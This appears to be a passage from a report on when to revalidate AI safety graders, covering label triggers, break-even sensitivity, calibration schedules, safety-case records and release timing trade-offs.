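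In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network. These requirements don't set how often a grader should be revalidated. An outdated grader could even help make a result reproducible by repeating the same mistakes each time. Internal validity is a stronger argument for revalidation, because a failure rate isn't valid if the grader can no longer recognise the failures.

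A new model version can break a grader by wording its refusals differently. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), staff of the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, suspected that refusals were lowering agents' scores on a set of hacking challenges. They searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few refusals. When they read transcripts, they saw that models refused in varied language, especially across model generations, and that some refusals contained none of the obvious words. They give no error rates for this example, and a language model would probably cope better with this variation than a keyword search.

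*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends checking a grader's labels against human labels on a held-out set and reporting measures such as precision and recall (sensitivity). Those figures describe only the systems in the held-out set, so the check can soon become outdated, as it did for three of the four headline models on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Which events need new labels

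Without an official list of triggers, testers have to work out which part of the old validation each change affects.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Are stored labels enough? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The grader's error rates on the new outputs | No |
| New system prompt | The same, because the wording of every answer may change | No |
| New output filter on the same model | Sensitivity to the failures that get past the filter | Partly |
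| New grader model, prompt or threshold | Every verdict the grader gives | Yes, if they come from the current system |
| New type of attack or task | Error rates on that type | No |
| Alarm from an anchor set | The grader's stability | Yes, to measure the change on those outputs |
| Alarm from changed outputs or disagreeing graders | Error rates on the current outputs | No |
| Result close to a decision threshold | Whether a small error would change the decision | Only if the labelled sample is large enough |

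Testers need fewer new labels when the change is a filter, because they can apply it to outputs they have already labelled. In this report's first example, the grader caught all 30 blatant failures and 6 of the 10 disguised ones. If a new filter blocks all the blatant failures and nothing else, the team can calculate without any new labels that the grader's sensitivity on the remaining failures is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

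That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 83%. It also assumes that the filter acts only on finished outputs and that attackers don't adapt. A red team whose attacks are blocked will look for others, and the stored outputs contain none of the failures it will find. The calculation is therefore enough to show that the old 90% no longer applies, but not to establish the new figure for a test with live attackers.

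When the grader changes, testers can run the new one on stored outputs and compare its verdicts with the existing labels. Crayton did this with Claude Sonnet 5 on the 288 responses from the earlier audit. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the reference labels on 94.8% of the responses, compared with 92.4% for the original scorer. Crayton treats the result as supporting evidence rather than independent validation, partly because Claude Sonnet 5 had also written some of the responses.

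Scores from a new grader also can't be compared with scores for earlier versions of the system unless testers kept the old outputs and re-grade them with the new grader. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, provider, code version and scoring settings.

Stored labels become less useful if a team also uses them to improve the grader. Suppose the team tries ten grading prompts on the same 40 failures, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring prompt will catch about 97% of the failures on average, by luck alone. Real prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller. The network advises teams that tune an evaluation to report final results on data not used in the tuning, and the same precaution works here.

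A new type of attack can cause most of the failures even if it is a small part of the test. Suppose 95% of prompts are familiar and fail 2% of the time, while 5% use a new jailbreak that works 40% of the time. The familiar prompts contribute 1.9 percentage points to the failure rate and the new ones contribute 2.0, so more than half of all failures are of a type for which the grader has no labels. If nothing else has changed, the team needs new labels only for responses to the new attack.

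### Results close to a threshold

A result near a limit can justify more labels even if neither the system nor the grader has changed. Suppose a developer will release a system only if its failure rate is below T. The grader flags a share q of the outputs and has a specificity of Sp. Setting the true failure rate to T in the equation for the flagged rate gives the sensitivity at which the system would only just meet the limit:

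break-even sensitivity = [q − (1 − Sp)(1 − T)] / T.

In the running example, q is 4.56% and Sp is 0.99. If T is 5%, the break-even sensitivity is (0.0456 − 0.0095) / 0.05, or about 0.72. The corrected failure rate is 4.0% if the grader still catches 90% of failures, but above 5% if it catches fewer than 72%. If T is 10%, the break-even sensitivity is about 0.37, so the grader could miss well over half of the failures before the system exceeded the limit.

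Testers can therefore check whether the grader's sensitivity could plausibly be below the break-even value. If the grader caught 36 of 40 failures by the current version, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at about 77%, which is just high enough for the 5% limit. If it caught 9 of 10, the interval starts at about 60%, which is high enough for the 10% limit but not the 5% one. The calculation keeps specificity fixed, so a careful team would repeat it with slightly higher and lower values of specificity.

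### What a calendar adds

Regular checks are most useful for catching unannounced changes. A provider may update a grader or change how it serves the tested model without notice. The International Network warns that model compression, software bugs and changes by the provider can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see in overall results. If testers check weekly, an unannounced change will affect results for at most a week before the next check, although that check may miss it.

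Testers can run this check on the grader with every test instead of on set dates. In Yitao Li's study, one verdict from the stronger grader cost $0.00156, so re-scoring all 200 anchors at that price would cost about 31 cents. The outputs were short, at about 600 tokens including the grading instructions. Re-scoring long agent transcripts would cost more, but usually much less than having experts label new ones.

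Revalidating on a schedule also protects against small updates that add up. If ten updates each lower a grader's sensitivity by 2 percentage points, it could fall from 90% to 70%, yet a team that checks only whether the latest update was minor might never revalidate. Testers should instead compare each new version with the last one they validated, and limit how many updates can pass between validations.

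Reference labels can also shift, because new labellers may join or experienced ones may become more lenient towards hedged answers. Testers can check for this by mixing a few previously labelled outputs into each new batch without telling the labellers. Otherwise, testers could mistake a change in the labelling for a change in the grader.

### Lengthening the interval after a pass

Laboratories face a similar scheduling problem with instruments such as scales and thermometers. They commonly lengthen the interval before the next calibration when an instrument passes and shorten it when one fails. This saves work on stable instruments and directs attention to unstable ones.

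Suppose testers apply the same idea to a grader, starting with an interval of four weeks. They double the interval after a pass and halve it after a failure, keeping it between one and 16 weeks. The grader passes if its measured sensitivity is no more than 10 points below the value in use. After a failure, the new measurement replaces that value.

This rule works well if sensitivity starts at 90% and falls by one point a week. In week 4 it is 86%, so the grader passes and the interval doubles to eight weeks. In week 12 it is 78%, so the grader fails and the interval returns to four weeks. The cycle then repeats. The value in use is never more than 12 points too high, and it is more than 10 points too high for only two weeks in every 12.

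Now suppose sensitivity stays at 90% until a new model version arrives in week 30, then falls straight to 55%. The grader passes its checks in weeks 4, 12 and 28, so the rule sets the longest gap yet, 16 weeks, and the next check isn't due until week 44. The team therefore uses the wrong sensitivity for 14 weeks. With a fixed four-week interval, it would have found the problem in week 32.

The calibration rule relies on a recent pass making an early failure less likely, which is reasonable for an instrument that wears out slowly. A grader with fixed weights doesn't wear out, but the outputs it has to grade can change suddenly. Past passes are only limited evidence of how often updates break a grader. After five passes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of updates that break it is still about 45%. After 30, it is nearly 10%.

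A grader can also pass under this rule by luck. Suppose the sensitivity estimate in use is 90%, the true sensitivity has fallen to 75%, and each check includes 40 failures. The grader would still catch at least 80% of them, and so pass, about 30% of the time. With ten failures per check, it would pass about 53% of the time. Since good safeguards produce few failures, a team could easily lengthen the interval between checks because its checks were too small to reliably detect the drop.

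A schedule better suited to AI systems would require new labels after every substantial update, whatever the grader's record, and reset the interval to its minimum each time. The interval could then lengthen between updates, when changes are more likely to be gradual. In the example, the team would label outputs from the new version in week 30 rather than week 44.

### Lessons from essay scoring and banking

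Organisations that score essays by machine often have people score some of the same essays throughout the year and compare the results. AI testers could similarly have people label a small random sample of outputs in every test, so that nobody has to guess which changes matter. But such a sample may contain too few failures to measure a grader's sensitivity. This differs from essay scoring, where essays vary across the whole scale and each one a person scores provides some information about the machine.

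Banks review the models behind their lending decisions on a schedule and after important changes, often using staff who didn't build them. Independent reviewers would help with graders too, because a team that wants to release an update has a reason to call it minor. Banks can also check their models against which borrowers eventually repaid. That check is much weaker for a safety grader, because developers rarely learn whether a chatbot's dangerous instructions would have worked.

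### What a safety case should record

A safety case that relies on a failure rate needs to state the conditions under which the rate was measured. Crayton argues that a grader is validated for a particular comparison rather than in general. The validation record should specify the outcome, the two conditions being compared, the target population, the sampling plan, and the versions of the grader and the labelling process. If any of these changes, the team should start a new record and keep the old one.

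Crayton designed this for comparisons between prompts. For the earlier comparison of safeguard configurations A and B, a record might look like this:

| Item | Example | What to do if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Specific, actionable help counts as a failure | Relabel stored outputs under the new rule |
| Comparison | Configuration B against configuration A | Label outputs from the configuration that changed |
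| Population | Requests in five areas of misuse, with September's jailbreaks | Label outputs for anything new, and reweight the rest |
| Sampling plan | 1,000 random tasks, with both outputs labelled | Recalculate, or draw a new sample if the old one doesn't represent the population |
| Grader | Model version, prompt and threshold | Re-score the stored outputs of both configurations |
| Labellers | Three experts who don't see the grader's verdicts | Have old and new labellers label some of the same outputs |

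A change to one item can reverse the conclusion. For example, a stricter rule for hedged answers could make B the safer configuration, as described earlier. Because the outputs stay the same, the team can relabel them without rerunning the test, as long as it kept their text as well as the labels.

Crayton also recommends deciding in advance how much grader error is acceptable, and writing down which conclusions the record doesn't support. This makes it harder for a team to decide, after seeing a favourable result, that a change to the system didn't matter. Crayton gives no universal limit, because the acceptable error depends on the decision.

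After checking a claim, the team gives it one of four outcomes:

- Retain it if the two conditions are comparable, the audit measured errors separately for each, the audit applies to the target population, and labels on the same cases support the claim.
- Qualify it if the evidence supports only a weaker claim that the team specified in advance, such as the direction of a difference but not its size.
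- Reject it if a reliable audit contradicts it.
- Quarantine it if the evidence can't answer the question.

A quarantined claim may still be true. In one of Crayton's comparisons, a prompt that appealed to authority led to 15 points more unsupported claims than another prompt, and the interval (6.3 to 24.3 points) excluded zero. Crayton quarantined the result anyway because the other prompt had told the model to assume that the invented thing existed. The two prompts asked for different things, so better labels couldn't have made the comparison fair.

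Quarantine is also a sensible default for a safety-case claim when the model version changes. The old labels still describe the old version, so a developer can usually keep using or return to that version while labeling the new one's outputs. But the claim that the new version is at least as safe is now unsupported, as is any risk estimate that depends on that claim, such as one based on the effort needed to evade the safeguards.

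Applied strictly, this would leave a developer that updates its system daily with almost no valid claims. The safety case could instead allow for some decline in the grader's sensitivity. With a 5% limit and a flagged rate of 4.56%, the developer could argue that the claim holds as long as sensitivity stays above 72%, and list the kinds of update that are unlikely to push it below that level. That argument needs evidence about how much sensitivity usually changes after a safeguard update. Li's coding agents provide such evidence for software patches, but safeguard testers would have to collect their own.

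### Weighing new labels against a delayed release

In the hidden regression, testers would need about 370 labels from the new version to find the 22 failures that would probably reveal the grader's drop in sensitivity. If each label takes five minutes, that is about 31 hours of work, or one day for five people. Finding out which version is safer takes about 3,100 labels, or roughly 260 hours. A team could do the smaller check first and do the larger one only if the grader fails it or the decision is close.

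Crayton suggests a similar sequence, starting with an audit just large enough to establish the direction of a difference. Even that can require many ratings. The study's paired audit needed 2,400, because two language-model raters labelled four responses for each of 300 cases. At five minutes per label, the same number of human labels would take about 200 hours.

A smaller audit may leave too much uncertainty to tell whether a difference exists. Crayton used 48 labelled responses for each prompt to correct an apparent difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

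Delaying an update also carries a safety risk, because the old version stays in use. Suppose a service receives 10,000 risky requests a day. An undetected regression of 2 percentage points would add 200 failures a day, or 19,600 over the 14 weeks in the earlier example. If the update is instead an improvement of 2 points, each day of delay allows 200 failures it would have prevented. If the only alternative is to release the update now and leave it unchecked for 14 weeks, waiting a day to check it is better whenever the chance of a regression is above about 1%.

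The developer could also release the update immediately and finish labelling the next day. A regression would then cause only 200 extra failures before the developer withdrew the update, so waiting would be better only if a regression were more likely than an improvement. This favours a quick release for a patch that blocks a jailbreak already in use. Releasing first doesn't work for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can recall the copies. It is also a poor choice if a single failure could do extreme harm, because the number of failures then understates the risk.

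A developer can release an update before the labels are ready and report that its failure rate is unknown until labelling finishes. A stale figure can do harm outside the team that produced it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer who sees only "4% failure rate" can't tell that the figure describes last month's model. If the developer published the system version, the grader version and the date of the last human labels next to the rate, the insurer could see that the figure was out of date and ask for a newer one.
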